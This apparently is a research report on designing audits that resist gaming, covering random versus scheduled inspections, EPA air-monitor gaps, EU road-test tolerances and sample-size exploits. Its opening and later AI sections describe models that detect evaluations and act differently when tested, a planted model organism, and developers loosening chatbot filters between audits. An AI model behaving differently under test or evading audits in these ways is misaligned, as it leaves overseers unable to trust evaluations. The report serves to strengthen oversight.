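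Evaluation awareness also does not seem to be a single ability. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of it across 37 open models and found that most were only weakly related. Apparent skill at detecting tests was mostly sensitivity to the format of benchmarks. Models that were better at detecting tests also tended to be less swayed by the framing of a harmful request (a correlation of −0.79), which suggests that good detection is not in itself a sign of bad behaviour.

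An auditor who can't predict the direction of the bias has to measure it by running the same task with and without the signs of a test. A more ambitious approach is to remove the signs. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking real conversations, stripping out identifying details, and having a new model respond from the same starting point. This resembles measuring a car's exhaust on the road. The method may not remove every clue. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the last messages in real conversations, ratings still varied with which model had written the original.

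Auditors with access to a model's internal workings can also try to make it act as if it were in deployment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to add a particular kind of note to its code during evaluations but not in deployment, much as Volkswagen's engine had one setting for tests and another for the road. When the researchers pushed the model's internal activity towards "deployment", it added fewer of these notes. Because they had planted the behaviour, they already knew how the model would act in deployment, which an auditor of a commercial model would not know.

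Developers can also tell people about a test without telling the model. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes that developers filter details of specific tests and oversight methods out of training data. Outsiders could still read and criticise the methods. Cam acknowledges that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument. Filtering also wouldn't stop a developer's staff from reading the same documents.

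### Keeping the criteria uncertain

Economists have studied when to keep an auditee uncertain about what will count. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses a worker with two tasks who knows which is easier, while the employer does not. If the pay formula is public, the worker can concentrate on the task that pays best for the effort. If the employer keeps the worker uncertain about how much each task will count towards pay, a worker who dislikes risk will spread effort across both.

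Suppose an auditee has 12 units of effort. Each point on measure A takes one unit and each point on measure B takes two. If the regulator rewards both equally, the auditee puts everything into A, scoring 12 on A and 0 on B. Now suppose the regulator will reward only one measure, chosen by a coin toss after the work is done. An auditee that cares only about its average reward still puts everything into A. But one that values a reward by its square root, a standard way to represent dislike of risk, does best by scoring 8 on A and 2 on B.

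The more balanced result comes with a lower total, 10 points instead of 12, and the auditee bears a risk that has nothing to do with how well it worked. Ederer and his co-authors find that opacity is most likely to beat a transparent scheme when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other and strongly dislikes risk. Small or closely correlated measurement errors also favor opacity.

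These conditions are hard for a regulator to meet. A company that would save a fortune by neglecting one measure has a strong preference. Becker inferred that many criminals liked risk, and an auditee who did would gamble on the coin toss. A penalty works better than a reward. If the penalty for neglecting B is 2 whenever the coin picks B, the average penalty is 1, which can deter even an auditee who is indifferent to risk. The coin toss then works as an ordinary random inspection, and the regulator can publish both criteria.

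### Random scrutiny and checks on outcomes

He's simulation of firms that learn to game a rule tests this more limited kind of randomness, with a legal limit that firms can learn precisely. Each firm chooses among seven strategies, from exceeding the requirements to openly breaking them. The full design combines random audit margins with intervention on signs of harm, which the regulator sees late and imperfectly. The table compares this design with versions that lack one part or both.

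| Design | Chance of an audit | Firms just inside the limit | Harm index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random margins and intervention on signs of harm | 12% | 38.3% | 0.177 |
| Intervention only | 12% | 38.9% | 0.179 |
| Random margins only | 12% | 39.7% | 0.197 |
| Neither, but more audits | 16% | 40.8% | 0.196 |

Increasing the number of audits by a third achieved less than monitoring for harm at the original budget, probably because a random inspection finds nothing wrong with a firm that is just inside the limit. Only a check on outcomes gives the regulator grounds to act against conduct that follows the rule but still hurts people.

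The gains are fragile. The reduction in firms near the limit disappears if "near" covers a wider band, and the share of firms using the most loophole-dependent strategy was slightly higher than under a precise rule that never changed (12.6 per cent against 11.4). In the main runs, a vague rule with no countermeasures had a harm index of 0.175, marginally better than the full design's 0.177. This is weak evidence for vagueness, because the model assumes, among other things, that precision makes loopholes more harmful, and it leaves out the courts and lawyers that firms need when they can't tell what a rule means.

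### Publishing everything and scoring the worst version

Burnat and Davidson take the opposite approach to secrecy. In their model of a platform that recommends posts, the auditor publishes the scoring method, the pass mark and the list of rewordings it treats as equivalent, and the platform then does whatever suits it best. Their repair, which gives every version of a message the worst score that any version receives, is meant to hold up even so. The guarantee, or certificate, is:

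share of harmful recommendations ≤ (repaired score ÷ α) + η

To find α, the auditor takes the worst score in each group of equivalent harmful messages, then the lowest of those scores. The result measures how reliably the scoring software recognises the harmful message it is most likely to miss. The term η allows for errors in grouping and labelling.

In their smallest example, a harmless post scores 0.10, and a harmful post scores 0.90 in its original wording but 0.10 when reworded. The platform's average score must not exceed 0.20. Without the repair, the platform can recommend only the reworded harmful post and still pass with an average of 0.10, even though everything it recommends is harmful.

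With the repair, both versions of the harmful post count as 0.90, so the platform no longer gains anything by rewording it. If h is the harmful share, the average score is 0.90h + 0.10(1 − h), which stays within 0.20 only if h is at most 12.5 per cent. (Burnat and Davidson report 10 per cent because their calculation moves in steps of five percentage points.) The certificate guarantees only a looser ceiling of 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or 22 per cent if there are no labelling errors, because it doesn't use the scores of harmless posts.

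In tests on 500 artificial catalogues of posts, the platform's most profitable choice was always fully harmful when the auditor scored each version separately. With the repair, which scores each group by its worst version, the harmful share averaged 11.6 per cent. The value to the platform fell from 0.887 to 0.684, so a platform has good reason to oppose the change. Scoring each group by its average instead left 26.6 per cent harmful.

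The error allowance, η, is the weak point. Even if reviewers label 95 per cent of posts correctly, an η of 5 per cent is too low, because a platform that finds the mislabelled posts can recommend only those. The auditor needs an error limit that holds for every version, which could mean checking each one. A harmful message that the software barely recognises in any wording also breaks the guarantee. If its worst score is 0.05, the ceiling is 0.20 ÷ 0.05, or 400 per cent, which rules out nothing. The auditor then has to report that message separately as uncertified.

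A platform could also lobby the auditor over which versions of a post count as equivalent. Adding genuine equivalents can't lower any post's score, but persuading the auditor to group harmful posts with harmless ones could make the labels wrong. Grouping too broadly also hurts honest platforms, because their harmless posts take on the scores of harmful ones.

An auditor applying the same principle to cars would treat a journey on rollers and a similar journey on the road as equivalent and record the dirtier result. Volkswagen would then have gained nothing from software that recognised the laboratory. This approach would work only if someone measured the car's emissions on the road, because a worst score covers only the versions of a test that the auditor has found.

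### Publishing the rule and hiding the draw

The main objection to secret criteria is due process. A company can't obey a standard it hasn't seen, and it can't show that an auditor misapplied one. Secrecy also makes it easier for an official to favour one company over another. These problems affect honest auditees as well as dishonest ones, and they matter more when a failed audit can close a business.

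The usual reply is to publish the rule and hide only the random draw that selects who is checked. He argues that randomisation should decide who gets reviewed or inspected "rather than make hidden substantive law". A sign of harm should normally lead to a review or a closer audit, not automatic liability, unless the law explicitly provides for that. The company should receive notice, reasons and a way to challenge the decision.

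For the chatbot developer that must meet a 95 per cent minimum for refusals, this could mean that the auditor publishes the topics, worked examples and the procedure for picking questions. Suppose the auditor holds 20,000 questions and draws 1,000 for each audit. A developer that has obtained 1,000 of the 20,000 would have seen, on average, 5 per cent of the questions in any draw. If its chatbot refuses 90 per cent of other dangerous requests, training it to refuse the stolen questions would raise the expected result only to 90.5 per cent.

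The developer still needs a way to check the draw afterwards. Before the audit, the auditor can publish a digital fingerprint of the chosen questions, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. After the audit, the auditor releases the questions, and the developer can confirm that nobody swapped them and dispute any that are faulty. Released questions can't be reused, so at four audits a year the 20,000 would last five years, and the auditor would have to keep writing new ones.

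This answers most of the due-process objection, but it doesn't stop an auditee that can recognise any test, whatever the questions. To prevent that, the auditor has to draw the sample from ordinary use, as was done with the cars in California. For a chatbot, that means using other people's conversations, so the auditor needs access to private data and a way to protect it.

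## How often should audits happen, and should they be predictable?

Suppose a factory can save money by switching off its pollution controls for a day, and a regulator can inspect it only one day in six. If the factory is caught, it forfeits that day's saving and pays a fine, for a total loss of $60,000. If the regulator publishes the inspection dates, the factory can switch off its controls on all other days at no risk, however small the saving. If the regulator rolls a die each morning and inspects on a six, the factory faces an expected loss of $10,000 each day it switches off the controls, so it keeps them on whenever the saving is smaller than that. Both schedules average about 61 inspections a year.

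The die makes the inspectors' workload uneven. A third of all six-day periods would have no inspection, and some would have two or three. A regulator might prefer to make exactly one visit in each period, on a day drawn at random. But after that visit, the factory's managers know they are safe until the next period starts. If every day is equally likely, that leaves an average of 2.5 safe days in six.

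### The inspection game

Game theorists began studying this problem during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to check each other's compliance with arms agreements. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, describe the simplest version, in which an inspector and an inspected party each choose without seeing the other's choice. If the inspector always inspects, the other side complies and the inspections are wasted. If the inspector therefore stops, the other side starts cheating. The only stable outcome is for both to act at random, with these probabilities:

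Chance of inspection = gain from cheating ÷ (λ × total loss if caught)

Chance of cheating = cost of an inspection ÷ (λ × total loss if caught)

Here λ is the chance that an inspection exposes cheating. If the factory saves $10,000 a day by cheating, an inspection costs $6,000, and inspections always expose cheating (λ = 1), the regulator inspects one day in six and the factory cheats one day in ten. If inspections expose cheating only half the time (λ = 0.5), the regulator inspects one day in three and the factory cheats one day in five.

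The second formula assumes that the inspector collects the fine. Kolokoltsov et al. also cite the political scientist George Tsebelis, who argued that a larger penalty changes how often inspectors inspect but not how often people offend. This holds if the inspector gains the same from catching a cheat whatever the fine. The inspector then responds to a higher fine by inspecting less, until cheating is as common as before.

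A regulator can avoid this by committing to a schedule in advance. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector has fewer visits than days, and the other side can count the visits. If the inspector publicly commits to a random device with known odds, the best odds are the same as in the game without commitment, but the other side now complies until the visits run out, then cheats as much as it likes.

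That result suggests a better way to schedule one visit in six days. For a factory that saves $10,000 a day, the paper's formula gives each of the first five days a 1-in-11 chance of a visit and the last day a 6-in-11 chance. The visit then tends to come late, so fewer safe days follow it.

| Schedule | Average safe days in six |
|---|---|
| A published date | 5 |
| One random date, with every day equally likely | 2.5 |
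| One random date, weighted towards the last day | 1.4 |
| A separate one-in-six chance each day | 0 |

Many rules require one audit a year, so an auditee that gets its surprise visit in February can relax until January. To prevent this, the regulator has to keep some chance of a second visit that year.

### When an announced audit works better

Random inspections can be too rare to deter anyone. If the factory saves $14,000 a day by cheating, an expected loss of $10,000 won't stop it on any day, while announcing the inspection date at least produces one clean day in six. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, applies this reasoning to school exams, using the policing of speeding drivers as a metaphor. The best rule depends on how hard it is to learn and to monitor. For students who find learning hard, Lazear concludes that teachers should announce exactly what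 the test requires, because incentives spread over the whole subject would be too weak to make them study.

The benefit comes from concentrating inspections on certain days, even if no single inspection is certain. To deter a violation that saves $14,000, the regulator needs a daily inspection chance of a little under one in four. It could announce a one-in-four chance on four named days and no inspections on the other two. That still averages one inspection in six days and produces four clean days.

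| Daily saving from cheating | Clean days in six with a published date | With a one-in-six chance every day | With a one-in-four chance on four named days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| $14,000 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| $20,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The factory has to know which days carry the higher risk. If the regulator kept them secret, the factory would assume a one-in-six risk every day, and if cheating saved it $14,000 a day, it would cheat every day. The regulator also needs a rough estimate of that saving, because at $20,000 the four-day plan fails completely and the regulator would have to concentrate on fewer days.

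### Audits that inform and audits that deter

Regulators also inspect to learn things, for example which schools parents should avoid. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, analyse a regulator with both aims. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes by chance, but effort makes high quality more likely. Inspections reveal the quality to the public, and the firm earns more when its reputation is better. The firm makes its best effort only if, at every moment, the next inspection is close enough:

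Expected value of e^(−(r + λ) × time to next inspection) ≥ k(r + λ) ÷ λ

In this formula, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, k is the cost of effort, and λ (not the λ used above) is how quickly quality changes. Effort today is worth less to the firm if the inspection is far off, because quality may have changed by then.

Suppose r is 0.1 a year, λ is 0.9 and k is 0.45, so the right-hand side is 0.5. With fixed dates, the firm's motivation is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. To keep the firm sufficiently motivated even then, the regulator has to inspect every 8.3 months, or 1.44 times a year. With random inspections, the expected wait is always the same, and an average of one inspection a year is enough.

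But a random inspection may come a week after the last one, when there is little new to learn. If the regulator values information as well as effort, the best policy can combine the two approaches. Each inspection starts a quiet period, which the authors call a "holiday". When it ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest into a pool from which it draws at random. Continuing the example, these are the costs of different quiet periods:

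| Quiet period | Firms inspected when it ends | Inspections per firm per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 |
| 3 months | 28% | 1.04 |
| 6 months | 65% | 1.17 |
| 8.3 months | 100% | 1.44 |

A three-month quiet period therefore does almost no harm. Quality changes slowly, so a firm that slacks during the quiet period may still have poor quality when the inspectors arrive. But the factory in the first example can switch its pollution controls back on overnight, so a quiet period would give it three months to pollute. Varas and colleagues note that restaurants, which could clean up just for a known date, typically get random hygiene inspections, while American aviation rules require aircraft checks at set intervals.

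### Maintenance work and research

The best timing also depends on what happens when people neglect their work. Suppose a guard at a chemical plant who neglects the job has an even chance each month of causing an accident that ends the contract. An inspection deters neglect only if the guard might still be there when it happens. A negligent guard has a 1-in-4 chance of lasting until an inspection at the end of the second month. If the plant instead tosses a coin to decide whether to inspect at the end of the first month or the third, the chance is the average of 1 in 2 and 1 in 8, or 5 in 16. The random inspection therefore deters neglect more, even though the average wait is the same.

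A guard who got through the first month without an inspection would know that none was due until the third. The plant should therefore keep the chance of inspection constant.

When a funder audits research, inspecting on a fixed date can be cheaper than inspecting on a random one. Suppose a researcher who works has an even chance each month of finishing the project, after which the funder no longer needs to inspect. A researcher who does nothing never finishes, so an inspection at any time will catch them. If the funder plans an inspection for the end of the second month, there is a 1 in 4 chance that an honest researcher will still need to be inspected. If the funder instead tosses a coin to choose between the end of the first month and the end of the third, that chance rises to 5 in 16. The random date therefore leads to more inspections of honest researchers without catching anyone extra.

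These examples assume that an inspection reveals any neglect since the last one. Some neglect leaves traces only gradually, as when a pipe corrodes. A second inspection soon after the first would then probably have the same result, which favours spacing inspections out. When traces build up gradually and neglect rarely causes an accident, fixed intervals are best even for maintenance work. If accidents are likely enough, the best schedule has a quiet interval after each inspection, some chance of an inspection as soon as that interval ends, and a constant chance of one at any time after that. Varas and colleagues recommend a similar schedule, but here the reason for the quiet interval is that evidence takes time to build up.

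Random and fixed dates do equally well if inspections reveal all past neglect, neglect causes no accidents, and work produces no breakthroughs. The factory in the first example could exploit published dates only because its inspectors checked just that day's exhaust. So a regulator that can't keep its dates secret may do better to invest in records of what happened between visits.

### What happened when American air monitors were off

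Air monitoring in the United States is a large test of a published schedule. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on particles in the air, and areas that exceed them face costly controls on industry. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch, so the EPA let some run only one day in six and published the dates every year.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to estimate pollution on the five days in every six when ground monitors were off. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning, and its data give estimates of the particles in the air in squares 10 kilometres wide. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was level across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the monitored day. On average, it was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, about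 the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

A natural cause is unlikely to repeat every six days, and Zou's other checks also suggest that the monitoring schedule caused the gap. When a site's monitor was retired, the gap closed because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. There was no gap at sites that monitored every day, or at sites that measured hazardous pollutants on a similar schedule but had no legal limit to meet. The gap was over 7 per cent when a county's particle readings had exceeded the annual limit in the previous month, and almost zero when its air had recently been clean.

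The evidence about who was responsible is less direct. Zou doubts that factories coordinated this themselves, partly because they don't usually see the previous month's readings. Local governments do, and they share the costs when an area fails. They were 10 per cent more likely to issue a pollution warning on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. These warnings ask residents to drive less and save energy. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many jobs in wood products, an industry whose plants have spare capacity and could move production between days.

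At sites that monitored one day in three, the average gap was under 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant, although Zou found a significant gap at sites far from any daily monitor. More frequent monitoring may therefore remove most of the gaming even if the dates stay public.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later compared estimated pollution from 2014 to 2020 on days when monitors were running and days when they were off. Pollution was about 9 per cent higher on off days at sites that monitored every third day, and about 4 per cent higher at daily sites, which sometimes go offline for reasons such as maintenance. Results for sites that monitored every sixth day were inconclusive. Air quality was significantly worse on off days at 151 of 423 intermittent sites (35.7 per cent) and at 22 of 609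 daily sites. It was significantly better on off days at 17 intermittent sites.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Zou's, which showed no significant overall gap at either daily or one-in-three-day sites. The investigators used a simpler model that did not adjust for weather or season, and they did not exclude wildfires. Their pollution estimates also drew partly on the monitors' readings, so an estimate might change on a day without a reading even if the air did not. The EPA replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but did not share them with the investigators. The investigators wrote that their results "do not indicate malicious behavior at any specific site". Zou's study is better evidence that people respond to the schedule, while the investigators' study is more useful for choosing which sites to examine.

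The EPA Office of Inspector General recommended giving the schedule only to monitoring agencies and their laboratories, and screening regularly for sites with suspicious gaps. The EPA stopped posting the schedule in December 2024, which makes the dates harder for a factory to find. But the state and local agencies that run the monitors still have them, and Zou's evidence points towards local governments. Anyone who learns one date can also work out the later ones while the cycle stays regular. A random calendar would prevent this, but technicians need to know the dates in advance, and Zou doubts that they would be kept from local polluters.

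Continuous monitors remove the need for a schedule. By 2025 they were also cheaper to run, at about $22,500 a year compared with $41,200 for a filter-based monitor, because technicians don't have to collect every sample. But they still measure the air in only one place. In 2017 Texas gave a company readings from its monitors every five minutes. According to a media report that the investigators cite, the company used them to adjust its emissions so that a nearby monitor would detect less. Oklahoma gave another of the company's plants similar access, then withdrew it after receiving the same kind of allegation.

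### AI systems that change between audits

An AI developer can change its product faster than a factory can. It can retrain the model, rewrite the model's hidden instructions, loosen a filter or send some users to a different model, and users may not notice. If a developer updates its chatbot every month and an auditor tests it every January, the public uses eleven versions a year that no auditor has seen. A known date also gives the developer time to put a stricter version in place for the audit.

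Fixed audit dates make results comparable, because the auditor can test every developer in the same week with the same questions. They also give developers time to prepare records. They work better for checking properties that are slow and hard to change, such as what a model learned in training, than for checking a filter that an engineer can switch off in seconds.

A regulator could instead require an audit before each release or large change. In the model by Varas and colleagues, a regulator's knowledge of a firm goes out of date gradually, which is why regular reviews make sense. Knowledge of an AI system goes out of date suddenly, when the developer changes it, so an audit triggered by the change is more informative than a scheduled one. It can also stop a faulty version before anyone uses it.

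The developer would have an incentive to keep its changes just below the threshold. Suppose the rule requires a new audit whenever an update lowers the chatbot's refusal rate for dangerous requests by more than two percentage points. If each version is compared only with the one before, four updates that each lower the rate by one point would take it from 97 per cent to 93, below the legal minimum of 95, without triggering an audit. If each version is compared with the last one audited, the third update would trigger an audit. The rule should also require audits after changes that can be identified without relying on the developer's own measurements, such as new model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), new tools or new instructions. The developer should be allowed to release urgent safety fixes at once and have them audited afterwards, because otherwise the rule would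 delay the improvements it is meant to encourage.

Release audits are also predictable, because the developer chooses when to release. A developer could pass the audit and then loosen the filter the next day. Random audits between releases address this. Suppose a regulator can afford 12 audits a year of a developer that makes four major releases. It could audit each release and spread the other eight audits at random, with the same small chance of an audit every day. A developer that loosened its filter for 90 days after a release would have about a 14 per cent chance of avoiding a random audit in that time. If the regulator held all 12 audits on published monthly dates, the developer could tighten the filter for each one and never be caught.

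A random audit works only if the auditor tests the public product through an ordinary account and without notice, because a developer who was warned could replace the filter within minutes. An unannounced date surprises the developer's staff, but it doesn't make test questions harder for a model to recognise.

Continuous monitoring, in which software scores a sample of real conversations every day, leaves a developer no gap between audits in which to behave differently. But software that scores thousands of conversations a day will miss things a careful auditor would find. A developer that sees the scores as they come in can also learn what the software misses, much as the Texas company allegedly learned from its monitor. The regulator could delay the developer's access to the scores. It could also use sudden changes in the scores to decide where to send auditors, which is how the EPA's watchdog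 wanted the agency to use its screening.

Good records would make the timing of audits less important. If the developer has to log which model, instructions and filter produced each answer, an auditor who arrives on a published date can still check a random day from three months earlier. The developer then gains nothing by tightening its filter for the visit, unless it can also falsify the log.

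## How much error should an audit forgive, and can frequency make up for it?

An auditor who arrives unannounced with the right questions still has to decide how large a discrepancy to overlook. Suppose a developer honestly reports that its chatbot refused 95 per cent of 1,000 dangerous requests, and an auditor tries another 1,000. The two results will rarely match, because each depends partly on which requests came up. An auditor who accused every developer whose figure differed from the audit's by more than one percentage point would accuse about 30 per cent of honest developers. A tolerance of two points would reduce that to about 4 per cent.

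The same tolerance protects developers who exaggerate. If the chatbot really refuses 93.5 per cent and the developer reports 95, the auditor has only about a one in four chance of finding a gap of more than two points. This kind of gaming takes almost no effort, since the developer only has to type a higher number. When the European Commission (2018) revised its rules for testing cars, it wrote that "some margin of tolerance is necessary" for the laboratory test to be possible, but that nobody should exploit it.

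### Europe's allowance for on-road tests

When the European Union began enforcing emission limits on the road in 2017, after the Volkswagen fraud, it multiplied each legal limit by a "conformity factor". Dornoff (2022) explains in *Euro 6e* that the factor was meant to cover measurement error in the portable instruments but "substantially relaxes" the limits. According to the Commission's Joint Research Centre, the limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars is 80 milligrams per kilometre. The table shows how much a diesel car could emit on the road at each stage.

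| Stage, and when it began for new types of car | Factor for nitrogen oxides | Permitted on the road (mg/km) | Factor for number of particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP, September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 | 1.5 |
| Euro 6d, January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 | 1.5 |
| Euro 6e, September 2023 | 1.10 | 88 | 1.34 |

The first factor was explicitly temporary, to give manufacturers time to adapt. The second was supposed to cover only the instruments' measurement error, but DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the road-test rules, reports that the Joint Research Centre, in a 2021 review, estimated the necessary margin for nitrogen oxides at 23 per cent. On that estimate, measurement error justified about 18 of the 34 extra milligrams that Euro 6d allowed, and the rest in effect raised the limit.

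The fall to 1.10 may look larger than it was, because *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) lowered the margins and changed how testers calculate the result at the same time. The old and new factors are therefore not strictly comparable.

The factors also caused a dispute about who may set a tolerance. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no authority to introduce the factors through its technical powers. The European Parliament then voted to end them by September 2022, but the member states' governments objected that the instruments were still inaccurate. A tolerance can change what a law requires as much as the limit does, which is a reason to make the same people responsible for both.

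Euro 7, the next set of rules, began to apply to new types of car on 29 November 2026. Its exhaust limits for cars are the same as before, although it counts smaller particles, according to ICCT (2024), the organisation that commissioned the road tests of Volkswagens. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) bases the road test on a United Nations regulation that has the same margins as Euro 6e, according to DieselNet. The European Commission's list of changes to that regulation doesn't mention the margins, so 1.10 and 1.34 appear to remain in force.

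The road test had a generous tolerance, but DieselNet credits it with forcing manufacturers to fit better exhaust treatment and greatly improving diesel cars' compliance. A loose limit on emissions in traffic can therefore do more good than a strict limit in the laboratory.

Manufacturers can also voluntarily give up some of the allowance by declaring a lower maximum for a model on the certificate that buyers receive. If cars of that model later exceed the declared value by more than the margin, the manufacturer must take corrective action even if the cars meet the legal limit. This lets a company with clean cars distinguish itself from one that uses the whole allowance.

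### When the auditee chooses the sample size

A conformity factor gives every manufacturer the same allowance. Statistical audits often set the tolerance by sample size instead, since small samples produce larger chance errors. This is fair to honest auditees, but a dishonest one can widen its tolerance by reporting on fewer cases.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate this. A company reports a score between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, which stand for six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms. The auditor sometimes checks the score and flags the report if:

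|reported score − verified score| > ε + 1.96 × √(reported score × (1 − reported score) ÷ n)

Here n is the number of cases behind the company's report, and ε is any extra tolerance the regulator grants, which is zero in the main runs. With a multiplier of 1.96, chance alone would trigger a flag about 5 per cent of the time.

For a score near 0.5 based on 1,000 cases, the tolerance is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,000), or 0.031. With 100 cases it is 0.098. If a company overstates its score by 0.05, the auditor will flag a report covering 1,000 cases but pass one covering 100.

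The benchmark includes five ways to game the reports. A company can:

- add 0.05 to its score in every round;
- report the score from two rounds earlier;
- make five estimates and report the highest;
- cut its sample from 1,000 cases to 100 whenever its true score is below 0.40, and add 0.05;
- add 0.05 only in rounds when it knows there will be no audit.

Burnat and Davidson tried five audit policies against them. The table shows the average number of rounds before each policy caught the first and fourth strategies. For the fourth, they started the true score at 0.30, so that the company used the small sample in every round.

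| Audit policy | Adding 0.05 every round | Adding 0.05 with a smaller sample |
|---|---|---|
| One audit, in the sixth round | 5 | Never caught |
| An audit every third round | 2 | Never caught |
| Four audits on random dates that the company knows | 1.3 | Never caught |
| An audit every third round that also flags any report on fewer than 500 cases | 2 | 2 |
| An audit every fourth round from the fifth, then every round once the auditor finds a gap above 0.04 | 4 | Never caught |

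The last policy shows why frequency can't fix a tolerance that is too wide. When the company used the smaller sample, the auditor noticed a gap of 0.05, became suspicious and audited every later round. But the gap was within the tolerance of 0.098, so the auditor passed every report. Escalation worked better against the company that kept its full sample, where it halved overstatement in unaudited rounds compared with an audit every third round.

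Cutting the sample also changes who is affected. Burnat and Davidson multiply each overstatement by the number of people it concerns. With audits every third round, a company that kept its full sample had a total of 400 among people covered by its unaudited reports and none among people left out. With the smaller sample, the total fell to 39 among people covered by those reports but rose to 534 among those left out, so an auditor who looked only at the reports would think the problem had shrunk.

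The fifth strategy defeated every policy, but only because the company knew the audit dates. When Burnat and Davidson kept the random dates secret, a company that added 0.05 in every round was caught in all 30 runs, after 1.3 rounds on average. A company that guessed the dates and was honest on the ones it guessed was also caught every time, after 2.1 rounds.

The benchmark simulates companies that gain nothing by gaming the metric, lose nothing when the auditor catches them, and don't change strategy during a run. It can show which false reports a rule would let through, but not which strategy a company would choose or how common each strategy is.

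### Setting a minimum sample

The same formula gives the minimum sample size a regulator needs. For a score near 0.5, a report must cover at least 385 cases to bring the tolerance below 0.05, and more than 2,400 to bring it below 0.02. Halving the smallest overstatement an audit can detect takes four times as many cases.

A fixed minimum would also flag a small platform that has only 300 cases to report. The regulator could let it combine several rounds or show that it has reported every case. Either way, the auditor needs to know how many cases exist, so that a platform can't pass off a selection of its cases as all of them.

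Another approach is to count the uncertainty against the auditee. Suppose the law requires a chatbot to refuse 95 per cent of dangerous requests. If the auditor passes any result that is below 95 per cent by no more than the margin of error, then under the benchmark's formula a chatbot can pass with 89 refusals out of 100, or 935 out of 1,000. If the auditor instead requires the result to be above 95 per cent by at least the margin of error, the chatbot needs 98 out of 100, or 962 out of 1,000.

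Developers benefit from small samples under the first rule and from large ones under the second. But the second rule effectively raises the standard, because a chatbot that refuses exactly 95 per cent would nearly always fail. It makes most sense where a missed violation does much more harm than a false accusation and the developer can easily supply more evidence.

### Can more audits make up for small samples?

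In the benchmark, the auditor learns the true score exactly. A real auditor usually has only a sample, so chance will sometimes expose an overstatement that the tolerance would otherwise hide. The following calculation is original to this report and assumes that the auditor draws a fresh sample the same size as the company's and that the score is near 0.5.

With 1,000 cases, the auditor's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.016, and the audit flags an overstatement of 0.05 about 88 per cent of the time. With 100 cases, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the audit flags the same overstatement about 17 per cent of the time. Even if the auditor checks 100 cases in every round, the chance of catching the overstatement in any given round is therefore only about 17 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent if the auditor checks 1,000 cases in a third of the rounds, chosen at random and kept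 secret.

| Measure | 1,000 cases in four of 12 rounds | 100 cases in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging a 0.05 overstatement in any one round | 30% | 17% |
| Chance of flagging an honest company at least once in 12 rounds | 19% | 46% |
| Penalty needed to offset a gain of 0.4 a round | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The last row uses Qazi's formula, which divides the gain from cheating by the difference between the failure rates of cheats and honest auditees. Small audits do badly on this measure because they often can't distinguish cheats from honest auditees.

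The larger audits also check 4,000 cases in total, compared with 1,200. If the regulator can afford only 1,200, it could check them all in one randomly chosen round. It would then flag an overstatement in that round 93 per cent of the time, but the chance of flagging one in any given round would be only about 8 per cent. Spreading the cases across the rounds would raise that to 17 per cent, with many more false accusations. So on a fixed budget, frequency can partly compensate for small samples, but it can't raise the chance of detection in any given round above that of a single small audit.

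### Repeated tests and small gaps that add up

More frequent audits wrongly flag more honest companies. When Burnat and Davidson simulated honest companies whose reports contained ordinary sampling error, each audit wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of them. Over four audits, between 16.5 and 19.5 per cent of honest companies received at least one flag.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With four audits, each one may wrongly flag only 1.25 per cent of honest companies, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.50 and the tolerance for 1,000 cases widens from 0.031 to 0.039. In the simulation, this kept the share of honest companies with any flag to 6.5 per cent or less. The wider tolerance also made cheats harder to catch. With audits every third round, the company that reported the highest of five estimates went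 undetected for 4.2 rounds on average instead of 2.7.

The correction lowers the chance of detection most when audits are small. If the auditor checks 100 cases in each of 12 rounds and wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of ever accusing an honest company, it has only about a 32 per cent chance of catching a company that overstates by 0.05 in every round. With four audits of 1,000 cases each and the same correction, that chance is more than 99 per cent.

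The small audits are weak because the auditor judges each one separately and discards the evidence. If the auditor pools the 1,200 cases at the end and compares the average report with the average result, the tolerance shrinks to 0.028. The auditor then catches the persistent exaggerator about 93 per cent of the time, with the same 5 per cent risk of failing an honest company. Pooling helps because honest errors tend to cancel out over several rounds, leaving the deliberate ones, which all point the same way.

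A cumulative limit, which caps the average gap over several audits as well as the gap in each, makes persistent small overstatements easier to detect. Suppose a company consistently overstates by 0.03, just inside the single-audit tolerance for 1,000 cases. One audit would flag it about 47 per cent of the time, compared with about 97 per cent for four pooled audits with a tolerance of 0.015.

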